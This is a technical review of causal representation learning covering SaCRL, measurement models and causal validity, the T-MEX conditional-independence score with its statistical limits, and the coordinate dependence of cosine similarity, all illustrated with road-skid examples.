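The second and third rows are the same in both towns, so a code for wetness has the invariance that IRM is designed to find. The last row differs, so the code depends on the town even when we know that a car skidded. A method that enforced the first kind of invariance would have to weaken or remove the code, even though wetness causes the skids. A code that always equals 0 would satisfy that invariance because it contains no information. Behnam and Wang argue more generally that enforcing the wrong invariance removes the causal signal along with everything else that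 varies between environments.

The opposite mistake can occur with a symptom. Suppose that 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it have a cough. If 10% of the patients at one hospital and 50% at another have the disease, the probability that a coughing patient has it is 50% at the first and 90% at the second. IRM would penalize a representation that encodes coughing for this difference, although the disease produces the cough in the same way at both hospitals.

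### Learning without knowing the causal structure

Choosing the right invariance seems to require knowing the causal structure in advance. Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, tries to infer both the structure and the representation from the data. For each kind of invariance, it measures how strongly the current codes violate it. These violations, V1, V2 and V3, are zero if the corresponding independence holds exactly. Each kind then receives the weight

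α_k = exp(−βV_k) / Σ_j exp(−βV_j).

Training minimises the prediction error in the environments where the model does worst, plus a penalty based mainly on the violations with the largest weights. The error term is essential because a constant code could have no violations. The parameter β starts low and rises during training, which shifts weight towards the smallest violation. If the violations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights at β = 1 are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, but at β = 50 the first weight is above 0.99. The penalty can therefore reflect all three structures early on, when the estimates are noisy, and depend almost entirely on one later.

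On synthetic data from the three structures, SaCRL identified the correct structure at least 95% of the time with 5,000 samples. With 500 samples, it was correct in 68% of runs when the outcome caused the features. On five data sets that Behnam and Wang built from published causal networks, it was correct in 75% to 95% of runs.

Its effect on predictions is less clear. In one test on handwritten digits, colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. A classifier that relied entirely on colour would score about 10% on the test images. SaCRL scored 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM, but random guessing between the two labels would score about 50%.

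Behnam and Wang argue that IRM scored low because it enforces the wrong invariance for this test, in which the label causes the colour. The evidence for this is weak. The difference between IRM and ordinary training is smaller than the variation between runs, and CIRCE, a method that enforces the invariance they consider correct, scored only 10.3%. They also chose the penalty strength using accuracy in the test environment, which a user facing new conditions could not do.

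In experiments that kept most of the network fixed, SaCRL also did better than the alternatives on three collections of ordinary pictures. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its average accuracy on the style left out of training was 64.3%, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training. But when the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ordinary training scored 95.1%.

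Nobody knows the true causal structure behind PACS, and SaCRL selected different structures depending on which style the researchers left out. Each time, it selected the structure whose invariance the codes violated least, but a statistical test rejected even that invariance. The selected structure was therefore only the closest of three candidates, none of which fit.

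## When a representation can stand in for the variable

Suppose a road agency wants to know how many skids a warning sign prevents. Operators switch the sign on more often in heavy rain, so the agency has to account for rain. Its only record of the weather is the camera's pictures, so it would have to use a code in place of the true amount of rain. For such cases, Yao and colleagues propose a fourth condition, causal validity, which requires the calculation to give the same answer with the codes as with the true variables.

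### Codes as measurements

In a measurement model, each code is a function of the hidden causal variables that feed into it:

code := h(its causal parents).

Yao and colleagues call h the measurement function. A code with only one parent exclusively measures that variable. The code C for the road therefore exclusively measures wetness, while an entangled code does not exclusively measure any variable. If a code has only one parent and h also leaves that parent's value unchanged, the code measures the variable directly.

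A code can exclusively measure its parent without keeping all the information about it. For example, a code that equals 1 in heavy rain and 0 otherwise exclusively measures rain, even though it doesn't distinguish drizzle from moderate rain.

The term "measurement model" comes from work on questionnaires and similar data. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006), in *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*, assume that every recorded variable is a linear function of its causes plus independent noise. Their procedure looks for groups of recorded variables that share a single hidden cause, then infers the causal relations between the hidden causes. It finds the groups from patterns in the correlations. If four test scores have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with one hidden ability and nothing else connects them, the correlation between any two scores is the product of their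 correlations with the ability. It follows that

ρ12 · ρ34 = ρ13 · ρ24 = ρ14 · ρ23,

and each product here is 0.30. A second hidden cause that affects two of the scores would usually break the equality.

The procedure keeps only pure measurements. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) defines a measurement as pure if it has a single hidden parent and, once that parent is known, carries no information about the other hidden variables or measurements. Yao and colleagues start with codes that an encoder has already produced and a hypothesis about which variables each code measures. The hypothesis may come from an identifiability theorem or from the needs of a calculation. They allow h to be nonlinear, and they keep codes that mix several variables, because some calculations work with mixed codes.

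To define causal validity, let g be a formula that computes a causal quantity from the distribution of the variables. The measurement model is causally valid for g if

g(Z) = g(code),

where Z stands for the true variables that the codes replace. Validity always refers to a particular g. The same code for rain can be valid in a study of the warning sign, where rain is a confounder, and invalid in a study of cloud seeding, where rain is the outcome.

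### A code for the outcome

Suppose blocking a drain raises the water on a road from 1 cm to 2 cm, and a code equals the cube of the depth in centimeters. The code rises from 1 to 8, so the estimated effect is 7 instead of 1. The code depends only on depth and determines it completely, which is all that many identifiability theorems guarantee, but it is still not valid for estimating the average effect. Blocking the drain on randomly chosen days would not remove the error, which comes from the code's scale rather than from confounding.

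Even a linear change of scale can change the estimated causal effect. Yao and colleagues consider a cause Z1 and an effect Z2 related by Z2 := aZ1 + e, with codes α1Z1 and α2Z2. The causal effect calculated from the codes is (α2/α1) · a, while the true effect is a. If a is 0.8, α1 is 2 and α2 is −3, the estimate is −1.2, which has the wrong sign and size.

A code that always increases with the outcome can also give the wrong sign for a treatment's effect, because the calculation compares averages. Suppose the code is the cube of the water's depth in centimeters. Without the treatment, the water is always 2 cm deep. With it, the water is 0 cm deep on half the days and 3 cm deep on the other half. The treatment lowers the average depth from 2 cm to 1.5 cm but raises the average code from 8 to 13.5.

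Yao and colleagues suggest either measuring the treatment and the outcome directly or calculating something that does not depend on the scale, such as mutual information. If the agency blocks the drain on a random half of days, and the depth is always 2 cm on those days and 1 cm on the others, the state of the drain provides one bit of information about the depth and one bit about its cube. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* similarly proves that the strengths of causal influences are the same in all equivalent solutions. But the state of the drain would still provide one bit if blocking it raised the water by only a tenth of a millimetre, so the agency can't tell from the mutual information whether the drain is worth repairing.

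Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that an arbitrary scale doesn't prevent exact predictions about interventions, because predictions about a rescaled variable are no harder to make than predictions about the original. By this argument, "blocking the drain raises the code by 7" is a correct causal claim, and the mistake is to read the 7 as centimetres. That seems right, but anyone who needs an answer in centimetres still has to calibrate the code.

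### A code for a confounder

The warning sign is a more favourable case. Let W be 0, 1 or 2 for light, moderate or heavy rain, each on a third of days. Operators switch the sign on with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 respectively. The average number of skids is 10 + 10W with the sign off, and 6 fewer with it on. Days with the sign on average 18 skids and days with it off average 16, so a plain comparison is misleading.

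The agency can correct for this with the same adjustment as the causal information bottleneck. The agency compares days with the same amount of rain, then averages the results over all amounts of rain. In each group the sign reduces skids by 6, so the estimate is −6. If the agency has only the code W³, with values 0, 1 and 8, it forms the same three groups under different labels and gets the same estimate. Yao and colleagues prove this for any invertible code, including codes for continuous variables.

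The proof requires the exact average number of skids for each value of the code, whatever the shape of that relationship. Yao and colleagues are therefore mistaken to cite it, in describing one of their simulations, for the claim that adjustment by linear regression also stays the same under any invertible transformation. In the example, skids rise by 10 with each step of W, which a straight line fits exactly. But no straight line fits steps of 10 at code values of 0, 1 and 8, so linear regression on the code removes only part of the confounding.

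| How the agency adjusts for rain | Estimated effect of the sign on skids |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | +2.0 |
| Separate groups for each value of W | −6.0 |
| Separate groups for each value of W³ | −6.0 |
| Linear regression on the sign and W | −6.0 |
| Linear regression on the sign and W³ | −4.4 |
| Separate groups for heavy rain and all other rain | −3.8 |

The code in the last row measures only rain but isn't invertible. It puts days with light rain and days with moderate rain in one group, and within that group the sign is still on more often when it rains more.

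The error may have had little effect in the simulation itself. The code predicted the confounder with an R² of 0.998, and if that score came from a linear regression, the code was close to a linear function of the confounder. The conference version of the paper adds a simulation with nonlinear causal relations. Yao and colleagues report that the average error in its estimated effect was 0.15 when the code measured only the confounder and 0.54 when the code mixed in another variable. They do not explain the 0.15. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the error varied little between data sets (standard deviation 0.03), but a regression with the wrong functional form would produce this kind of error.

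Noise in the code also leaves some confounding in place. Yao and colleagues suggest treating noise as one more hidden variable, which keeps the measurement model correct. But a noisy code does not determine the amount of rain, so the proof no longer applies. Silva and colleagues warn about a common form of this problem in the social sciences, where researchers average several noisy measurements and use the average in a regression. Their estimates would be wrong even with unlimited data.

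### Several confounders in mixed codes

Suppose now that darkness, like rain, causes skids. Let R be 1 on rainy days and D be 1 on dark days. R and D are independent, and each is 1 with probability one half. Rain adds 10 skids, darkness adds 5, and the sign again prevents 6. Operators switch the sign on with probability 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't.

An encoder produces the codes R + D and R − D. Each code mixes rain and darkness, but every combination of the two gives a different pair of values. If the agency groups days by both codes, it compares only days with the same rain and darkness. The estimate is −6, the same as with a separate code for each variable.

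The agency needs both codes. If it uses only the sum R + D, it groups rainy, bright days with dry, dark ones. In that group the sign is mostly on when it rains, and the estimate is −3. The average over all groups is −4.5.

The mixture must also contain the right variables. Suppose an encoder mixes rain with the number of tow trucks on the road, and one truck comes for every skid. If the agency adjusts for codes that determine both variables, it compares only days with the same number of trucks, and therefore the same number of skids, so the sign appears to have no effect. Adjusting for tow trucks would be wrong even if the encoder separated them perfectly from rain, because they are a consequence of the outcome.

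*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) distinguishes identifying the hidden variables from identifying the causal quantity of interest, and uses its learned representation only to adjust for confounders. The representation recovers the hidden variables up to an affine mixture, which is enough for adjustment, so the method does not need the stronger assumptions that would separate them.

### Why unique recovery is a different standard

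A mixture of variables can work better for a given calculation than a separate code for each variable, although separate codes usually count as the better result in identifiability theorems. Linear regression on both R + D and R − D gives the correct effect of the sign, because a weighted sum of the two codes can undo the mixing. Linear regression on W³ gives the wrong effect, even though W³ encodes only one variable.

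Some calculations require even less. An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment, has no connection to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Random changes in the voltage supplied to the warning sign could serve as one, if low voltage sometimes turns the sign off. When the outcome Y equals βT plus terms unrelated to the instrument I, where T is the treatment, the effect is

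β = Cov(Y, I) / Cov(T, I).

Yao and colleagues show that an invertible code for I gives the same β. Their derivation also works for any function of I that is correlated with the treatment, because replacing I with that function multiplies both covariances by the same factor. A code that records only whether the voltage was high or low would therefore be valid, although nobody could recover the exact voltage from it. With limited data, a cruder code may make the estimate less precise.

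### When a measurement model is true

All these results assume that the agency has the right causal model. It has to know, for example, that rain affects both the sign and the skids, and that tow trucks come after skids. Yao and colleagues consider the model of the hidden variables true if it agrees with the results of randomized studies. If that model is true and the measurement model is causally valid, they call the measurement model true as well.

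This answer assumes that it is clear what randomizing a hidden variable means. Jørgensen and colleagues show that it is often unclear, using total cholesterol as an example. In a simplified model, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which are independent and have equal variance. Each unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. In observational data, one more unit of total cholesterol goes with a score 0.5 higher on average, so a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease predicts an effect of 0.5.

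A randomized study could raise total cholesterol by one unit in several ways. Raising only LDL increases the score by 2, while raising only HDL lowers it by 1. Raising both by half a unit increases the score by 0.5, which matches the model. So whether the model is true in Yao and colleagues' sense depends on which of these studies counts as an intervention on total cholesterol.

It may be tempting to count only the studies in which nothing else changed. But if researchers use the model itself to decide what should have stayed the same, they will accept a study as an intervention only when its result matches the model's prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every model that fits the observational data passes every test. They also prove that four reasonable requirements together lead to the same rule:

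- If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count as an intervention.

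To make a model testable, researchers have to give up at least one of these requirements. They could count only the simplest action that sets a variable to a given value as an intervention, but they would then have to define "simplest" without using the model. Experimenters often agree on what counts as a proper intervention on rain or a drug dose, but Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that such agreement exists for variables that an encoder has found in pixels.

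They conclude that identifiability does not guarantee correct predictions about interventions. A theorem may show that the data from certain environments allow only one answer, but a later intervention may be one that none of those environments included. They also conclude that a system can have several valid causal representations. Even a representation that always equals 0 satisfies their definition of validity, so researchers still have to say what they want a representation for.

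Agreement with randomized studies also depends on how the studies measure the hidden variables. If two randomized studies of the blocked drain both used the cubed code, they would agree on an effect of 7, and both would be wrong about the depth in centimetres. To find the error, somebody would have to measure the depth directly on at least a few days and compare the measurements with the code.

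## Checking with conditional independence tests

Anyone who has measured the true variables on some days can also use conditional independence tests to check whether a code responds to something other than the variable it should represent. Yao and colleagues built a score for representations from these tests.

### Why plain independence is the wrong test

The null hypothesis of an independence test is that two quantities carry no information about each other. The test computes a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much dependence in the data if the null hypothesis were true. A researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below a significance level chosen in advance, usually 0.05. A valid test at this level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. If the power is low,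 failing to reject is only weak evidence that the quantities are independent.

A code can measure one causal variable perfectly without being unconditionally independent of the others. In the road example, the code R measures rain perfectly. It was 1 on 30 of the 35 wet days in the 100-day record and on none of the 65 dry ones, so any reasonable test would show that R and wetness are dependent. They are dependent because rain and wetness are.

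The right null hypothesis is that the code carries no information about wetness once we know whether it rained. R satisfies it because R was 0 on all 70 days without rain and 1 on all 30 rainy days.

The code C, which tracks wetness, is not independent of wetness given rain. On the 70 days without rain, C was 1 on exactly the five days when the truck wet the road. If C and wetness were unrelated on those days, every way of placing five 1s among 70 days would be equally likely. Only one of the roughly 12 million ways matches the truck's visits, so the p-value is about 0.00000008. The rainy days add no evidence because the road was wet on all of them. Without the truck's visits, no test could have distinguished C from R.

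### The T-MEX score

Yao and colleagues call their score test-based measurement exclusivity (T-MEX). It takes four steps to compute:

1. Make a table with a cell for every pair of a code and a causal variable. Enter 1 if the code should depend on the variable according to the measurement model, and 0 if it should not.
2. For each pair, test the null hypothesis that the code is independent of the variable given all the other causal variables.
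3. Make a second table, with 1 where the test rejects and 0 where it does not.
4. Count the cells in which the two tables differ.

A score of 0 is best. Suppose the variables are rain, wetness and daylight, code A should measure rain, and code B should measure daylight.

| Code and variable | Expected | Test result | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and rain | 1 | 1 | no |
| A and wetness | 0 | 1 | yes |
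| A and daylight | 0 | 0 | no |
| B and rain | 0 | 0 | no |
| B and wetness | 0 | 0 | no |
| B and daylight | 1 | 0 | yes |

T-MEX is 2. Code A seems to also encode some wetness. Code B may not encode daylight at all, or it may encode it too noisily for the test to detect. The score is the same either way, so the table is worth reporting with it.

Even a perfect encoder will sometimes score above 0. If the tests are valid at level α and have power of at least β, each expected 0 causes a mismatch with probability at most α, and each expected 1 with probability at most 1 − β. The average score of an encoder that matches the expected table is therefore at most

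α · (number of expected 0s) + (1 − β) · (number of expected 1s).

With four 0s, two 1s, α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, the bound is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Yao and colleagues prove it for tests that each use a separate sample. Separate samples seem unnecessary, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the tests share data. Sharing data only makes the errors more likely to occur together.

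### Two tests that T-MEX can use

T-MEX works with any conditional independence test. Yao and colleagues mostly used the projected covariance measure (PCM), which comes from Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*. It checks whether wetness improves a prediction of the code that already uses rain:

1. Split the days at random into two halves.
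2. On the first half, fit a model that predicts the code from rain and wetness, and subtract the part that rain alone can predict. The result is a function f that estimates how much wetness changes the prediction. PCM gives f less weight where the code is noisier.
3. On the second half, predict the code from rain alone and record the errors. Also subtract from f anything that rain still predicts.
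4. For each day in the second half, multiply the error by the adjusted f, and call the product L.

The test statistic is

T = √n · mean(L) / standard deviation(L),

where n is the number of days in the second half. If wetness adds nothing, T varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, and the test rejects at the 5% level when T exceeds 1.64. The split ensures that an accidental pattern in the first half does not count as evidence in the second. Since the result depends on the split, Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging T over several splits.

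*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) introduces a simpler test, the generalised covariance measure (GCM). It predicts both the code and wetness from rain and checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. Lundborg and colleagues show that this test can miss dependence. If wetness is a standard Gaussian variable unrelated to rain, and the code is the square of wetness plus noise, the errors have zero correlation even though the code depends on wetness. PCM can detect this dependence if its regression method is flexible enough for f to learn the square. In their main simulation, however, Yao and colleagues ran PCM with linear regression, which is not flexible enough.

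PCM also checks only the average of the code. Suppose a code equals rain plus or minus wetness, with a coin toss deciding the sign. Wetness then changes how widely the code varies but not its average, and PCM has no power to detect that. This problem doesn't arise for a code with only two values, because its average determines its whole distribution.

Kernel tests look for any kind of dependence. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two observations are. The kernel-based conditional independence (KCI) test, presented in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (Zhang et al., 2012), computes the similarity of every pair of days, once for wetness and once for the code. It then uses a regression to remove what rain accounts for, as *Testability of Reverse Causality Without Exogenous Variation* (2021) describes. For each pair of days, it multiplies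 the two adjusted similarities, then adds up the products. The total is large if days with similar wetness also have similar codes after removing what rain accounts for in each.

Comparing every pair is slow. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), the running time typically grows with the cube of the sample size, so a test on twice as many days takes eight times as long. Faster approximations exist.

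### The simulation

Yao and colleagues first tried T-MEX on five simulated variables, where each e is independent noise with variance 1:

- Z1 := e1
- Z4 := Z1 + e4
- Z5 := Z1 + Z4 + e5
- Z2 := Z1 + Z5 + e2
- Z3 := Z1 + Z2 + e3

The researcher wants to estimate the effect of Z4 on Z5, and the true effect is 1. Z1 confounds the two, but the researcher has only a learned code for it. Z2 and Z3 are consequences of the outcome Z5, so a code that contains them is a poor substitute for Z1.

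They compared three codes. Model A comes from an encoder trained for about 50,000 steps, and model B from one trained for only 51. For model C, they added 0.2 Z2 − 0.1 Z3 to model A's code. They tested each code against Z1, Z2 and Z3 on 50 simulated data sets of 4,096 observations each. The expected table has a 1 for Z1 and a 0 for both Z2 and Z3, so with full power the bound is 0.1.

| Model | Average T-MEX | R² for Z1 | R² for Z2 | R² for Z3 |
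|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| C, deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

Model A's average corresponds to one mismatch in 6 of the 50 data sets, which is close to what the bound allows. Model C had two mismatches in every data set. R² would be misleading here because it is lower for Z2 and Z3 in model C, which contains them, than in model A, which does not.

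The reported average and standard deviation for model B imply exactly one mismatch in 41 of the 50 data sets. Yao and colleagues interpret the results as a mixture of all three variables, but a mixture would give a score near 2. The single mismatch may come from the training method, which uses two views of the system, one generated from Z1 and Z2 and the other from Z1 and Z3. A code computed from the second view alone cannot depend on Z2 once we know Z1 and Z3, so its correct score would be 1.

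They also plot the error in the estimated effect against T-MEX, on a scale marked up to 0.20, and report a strong correlation. For model C, the error can be calculated from the equations. The R² values in the table match a code of about −Z1 + 0.2 Z2 − 0.1 Z3, and a linear regression that adjusts for this code gives an estimated effect of 1.22, an error of 0.22. With no adjustment, the estimate is 1.5.

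The correlation would not hold for every code. If the code were random numbers, the estimate would stay at 1.5, an error of 0.5. The code's average T-MEX would be about 1.05, with 0.95 coming from the missing dependence on Z1 and 0.05 from each of the other two tests. Random numbers would therefore score much better on T-MEX than model C, even though model C removes more than half of the confounding.

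A score of 0 does not guarantee a correct estimate either. The road agency's code that only separated heavy rain from all other rain would match the expected table, but adjusting for it gave the wrong effect for the warning sign. In the nonlinear simulation by Yao and colleagues, the code that left an average error of 0.15 had a T-MEX of 0.01. The score can show that a code contains the wrong variable, but not whether the code retains enough of the right one or whether the regression has the right form.

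### How much the choice of test matters

Yao and colleagues repeated the simulation with two other tests and found that the models kept the same order.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCM with linear regression | 0.12 | 1.18 | 2.00 |
| PCM with random forests | 0.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| KCI | 0.04 | 0.16 | 2.00 |

They describe T-MEX as consistent across tests, which is true of the order of the models but hardly of model B's scores. The reported average and standard deviation for KCI imply that model B scored a perfect 0 in 43 of the 50 data sets. Someone using KCI on a single data set would probably have concluded that model B, an encoder trained for 51 steps, measured Z1 and nothing else.

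In another simulation, one code mixed two variables, and the causal relations were weak. T-MEX averaged 1.01, correctly indicating one mismatch, while R² and MCC both rounded to 1.0000. But with an MCC that high, the second variable can have accounted for only a tiny share of the code's variance. T-MEX, with enough data, counts a trace of another variable as heavily as an equal mixture.

### The ant videos

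The second experiment uses ISTAnt, a set of 44 videos of ants in groups of three, recorded during a randomised trial of how exposure to a pathogen affects grooming. People have labelled only some of the videos, so estimating the effect from all of them requires a classifier to label the rest. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers on features from DINOv2, an existing image network, varying the architecture, training settings and random seed. They compared only the classifiers with an accuracy above 80%.

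The code here is the predicted label, which should depend on whether the ants are grooming but not on whether the experimenters exposed them. The tests detected the dependence on grooming for every classifier compared, so T-MEX was 1 if the predicted label still depended on exposure given the true label, and 0 if it didn't.

Such a dependence can make exposure seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that ants groom in half of all frames whether or not they were exposed, and that a classifier never reports grooming that did not occur. If it detects 90% of the grooming by exposed ants but only 80% of the grooming by unexposed ants, it will report grooming in 45% and 40% of frames respectively, an apparent effect of 5 percentage points.

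The classifiers with a T-MEX of 0 estimated the effect of exposure more accurately on average, and their errors varied less. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by the ranks of their values, gave a p-value of 0.0047. This is reasonable evidence of a difference, but it does not measure the size of that difference. The test also assumes that the classifiers are independent, although they use the same videos and image features and many differ only in random seed. The classifiers with a T-MEX of 0 were also more accurate at labelling, which could explain part of their advantage.

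A classifier with a T-MEX of 0 can still give the wrong effect. If it misses 20% of the grooming in both groups, its label does not depend on exposure once the true label is known. But if exposed ants groom in 50% of frames and the others in 30%, the classifier detects grooming in only 40% and 24%, so the estimated effect is 16 percentage points instead of 20.

T-MEX has a practical advantage in this setting. To measure the error in the effect directly, researchers need a labelled sample that closely resembles the whole trial. T-MEX can use a less representative sample, provided that the way the sample is selected does not change how the predicted label depends on exposure and grooming.

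### Why every test needs an assumption

Shah and Peters proved a limit on tests that condition on a continuous variable, such as the amount of rain. If such a test keeps its false alarm rate at 5% or less for every continuous distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution that violates it. A researcher could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting one time in 20 at random. This result is much stronger than the claim Yao and colleagues cite it for, that no valid test has power against all alternatives.

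The proof works by hiding one variable in the distant digits of another. Suppose a code depends on both rain and wetness. For a day with 3.2 mm of rain and a wetness reading of 47, the proof changes the rainfall to 3.2000000047 mm, and it alters every other day in the same way. The data are almost unchanged, so a test that rejected the null hypothesis will generally still reject it. But anyone who knows the altered rainfall can now read the wetness from its last digits. Wetness therefore adds no information about the code beyond what the altered rainfall provides, so the null hypothesis is true and the rejection is a false alarm. The full proof adds noise to make the altered variables continuous, and it covers every possible test.

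The theorem does not apply if rain is simply present or absent. A researcher can then test the rainy and dry days separately, as in the 100-day record. The theorem also does not apply to unconditional independence tests, because shuffling the codes among the days shows how much dependence to expect by chance.

For a continuous variable, a useful test has to rule out some distributions in advance. GCM and PCM do this by assuming that a regression can learn how the average code depends on rain. GCM also assumes that a regression can learn how average wetness depends on rain, and the product of the two mean squared prediction errors must shrink faster than 1/n. Regressions can fail on ordinary data, not only in contrived cases such as wetness hidden in the tenth digit of the rainfall. If a code is the cube of the rainfall, a linear regression on rain leaves a curved pattern in the errors. If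 wetness also depends nonlinearly on rain, that pattern can look like an effect of wetness, and the test may reject a code that contains only rain.

The theorem also affects the bound on T-MEX, which assumes both a guaranteed false alarm rate and high power. Without restrictions on the distributions, the power β cannot exceed 0.05. The bound in the simulation would then rise from 0.10 to 1.05, which is what random numbers score on average.

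### Correlated variables and weak tests

Even a test whose assumptions hold may have too little data. Let Z1 be the amount of rain and Z2 := 0.8 Z1 + e the wetness of the road, where Z1 has variance 1 and e has variance 0.36. A code equals Z1 + 0.1 Z2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. For an 80% chance of detecting the wetness at the 5% level, a test based on linear regression needs about

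n = (2.8 / r)²

days, where r is the correlation between the code and wetness after removing the effect of rain. Here r is 0.12, so the test needs about 550 days. If rain determined wetness more closely, so that e had a variance of 0.01, r would be 0.02 and the test would need almost 20,000 days to find the same admixture.

Strong correlation between the variables therefore helps a mixed encoder score well under T-MEX, as it does under MCC. More data can correct this for T-MEX but not for MCC, which stays high. A researcher who reports a low T-MEX should also show that the test would have detected a mixture large enough to matter, for example by deliberately adding a little of another variable to the code, as in model C.

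### Many tests

Each code is tested against each variable, so ten codes and ten variables require 100 tests. The expected table then has ninety 0s, so a perfect encoder may have 4.5 false alarms on average at the 5% level. Yao and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni–Holm correction for large numbers of tests. It compares the smallest of the 100 p-values with 0.05/100, the next smallest with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops rejecting at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it also makes real mixing harder to detect.

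To show that T-MEX works with many variables, Yao and colleagues ran it on up to 50 variables and 50 codes, where each code was an exact copy of one variable. Once we know the variable, its copy is fixed, so false alarms are very unlikely. The average score with 50 variables was 0.09, although the bound would allow about 122 mismatches in 2,500 tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many false alarms to expect from realistic codes, or whether the tests would detect mixing among 50 variables.

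In a separate experiment, adding noise to the codes raised the average score from 0.01 to 0.39. Yao and colleagues consider this largely consistent, because independent noise does not change which variables a code depends on. The increase may be partly due to false alarms returning to their normal rate.

### Variables that determine each other

T-MEX conditions on all the other causal variables, which is a problem when those variables determine the one being tested. In the electrical circuit, the current I and the resistance R fix the voltage V, so once we know them, no code can add information about V. The same applies to I given V and R, and to R given V and I. With an ideal test, an encoder with a perfect code for each of the three would miss all three expected dependences and score 3, the same as random codes. A test based on linear regression might give the perfect encoder a better score,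 but only because it cannot represent the product of I and R and so treats part of the voltage as unexplained.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues included T-MEX in their stress tests, using a version where 1 is the best score. For perfect encoders of five or more variables, the score stayed near 1 however strongly the variables were correlated. T-MEX returned no value with 50 samples or with only two variables, and they group it with the scores that need about 500 samples to be trustworthy. They conclude that it partly meets their requirements for correlated variables and random codes, but fails those for dropped variables and extra codes. They also say T-MEX measures how codes respond to interventions, which is wrong because its conditional independence tests need only observational data.

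None of the 62 papers in their survey used T-MEX, but the survey ended in 2025, the year Yao and colleagues introduced it. Like MCC and R², T-MEX requires samples of the true variables. The researcher must also decide which variables to list. Removing voltage from the list for the circuit makes the remaining tests meaningful, but T-MEX then treats a perfect voltage code as a mixture of current and resistance.

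## Checking with cosine similarity

R², MCC, DCI and T-MEX all require samples of the true variables, which researchers who study language models rarely have. They often compare directions inside the network instead. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers use it for several different comparisons:

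- Two concept directions in the same network, such as those for gender and language. Many people take a value near 0 as a sign that the network keeps the concepts separate.
- A learned feature and a true direction, which the researcher usually knows because the data are synthetic.
- Two codes over many inputs. Each code becomes a long vector with one entry per input.

### Two codes over many inputs

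Over the first 100 days on the road, rain and the code C are both vectors of 100 zeros and ones. Both equal 1 on 30 days, so u · v is 30. The lengths are √30 and √35, which gives a cosine of 0.93. If we first subtract each vector's average from its entries, the cosine drops to 0.89, the same as the correlation between C and rain. The two always agree after centring, because the Pearson correlation is

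corr(a, b) = Σ (ai − ā)(bi − b̄) / √(Σ (ai − ā)² · Σ (bi − b̄)²),

which is the cosine of the centred vectors. A centred cosine is therefore no better than a correlation at distinguishing a code for rain from a code for wetness.

Without centring, the cosine can be high even if there is no correlation. Two codes that vary independently around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a cosine of 0.99 because almost all of each vector's length comes from its average.

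### The value depends on the coordinates

Comparing two directions raises a different problem. Suppose a network's activations have two entries, and the directions for two concepts are (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Coordinates | First direction | Second direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Second axis tripled | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 0.32 |
| First axis tripled | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | 0.95 |

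Dividing the next layer's weights for the stretched axis by three undoes either change, so the network's output stays the same. Stretching and skewing the axes together can give these two directions any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. Only directions that are exactly parallel or opposite keep their cosine under every such change.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix, and multiplied the weights of the final layer by the inverse. The predictions did not change, but the cosine similarity between the hidden vectors of two images changed by 0.13 on average. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the average change was 0.05.

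Cain also states that about 28% of each image's nearest neighbours changed in the digits experiment. This figure is one minus the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neighbours two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. If two lists of ten have an overlap of 0.72, they share about 8.4 neighbours, so only about 16% of the neighbours changed.

The more the matrix distorts the representation, the more the cosine similarities change. A rotation leaves them unchanged. When the matrix stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the average change on CIFAR-10 was 0.08, and 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour. The algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same, so the experiments add only a measurement of how much the cosines change, for one layer of two small networks.

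The problem was already known in recommender systems. Cain recounts that Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in 2024 that cosine similarity can give arbitrary results in matrix factorisation. A matrix factorisation model might predict how much a person likes a film by taking the dot product of a vector for the person and a vector for the film. Tripling one entry in every film's vector and dividing the same entry in every person's vector by three changes the cosines between films but leaves every prediction the same.

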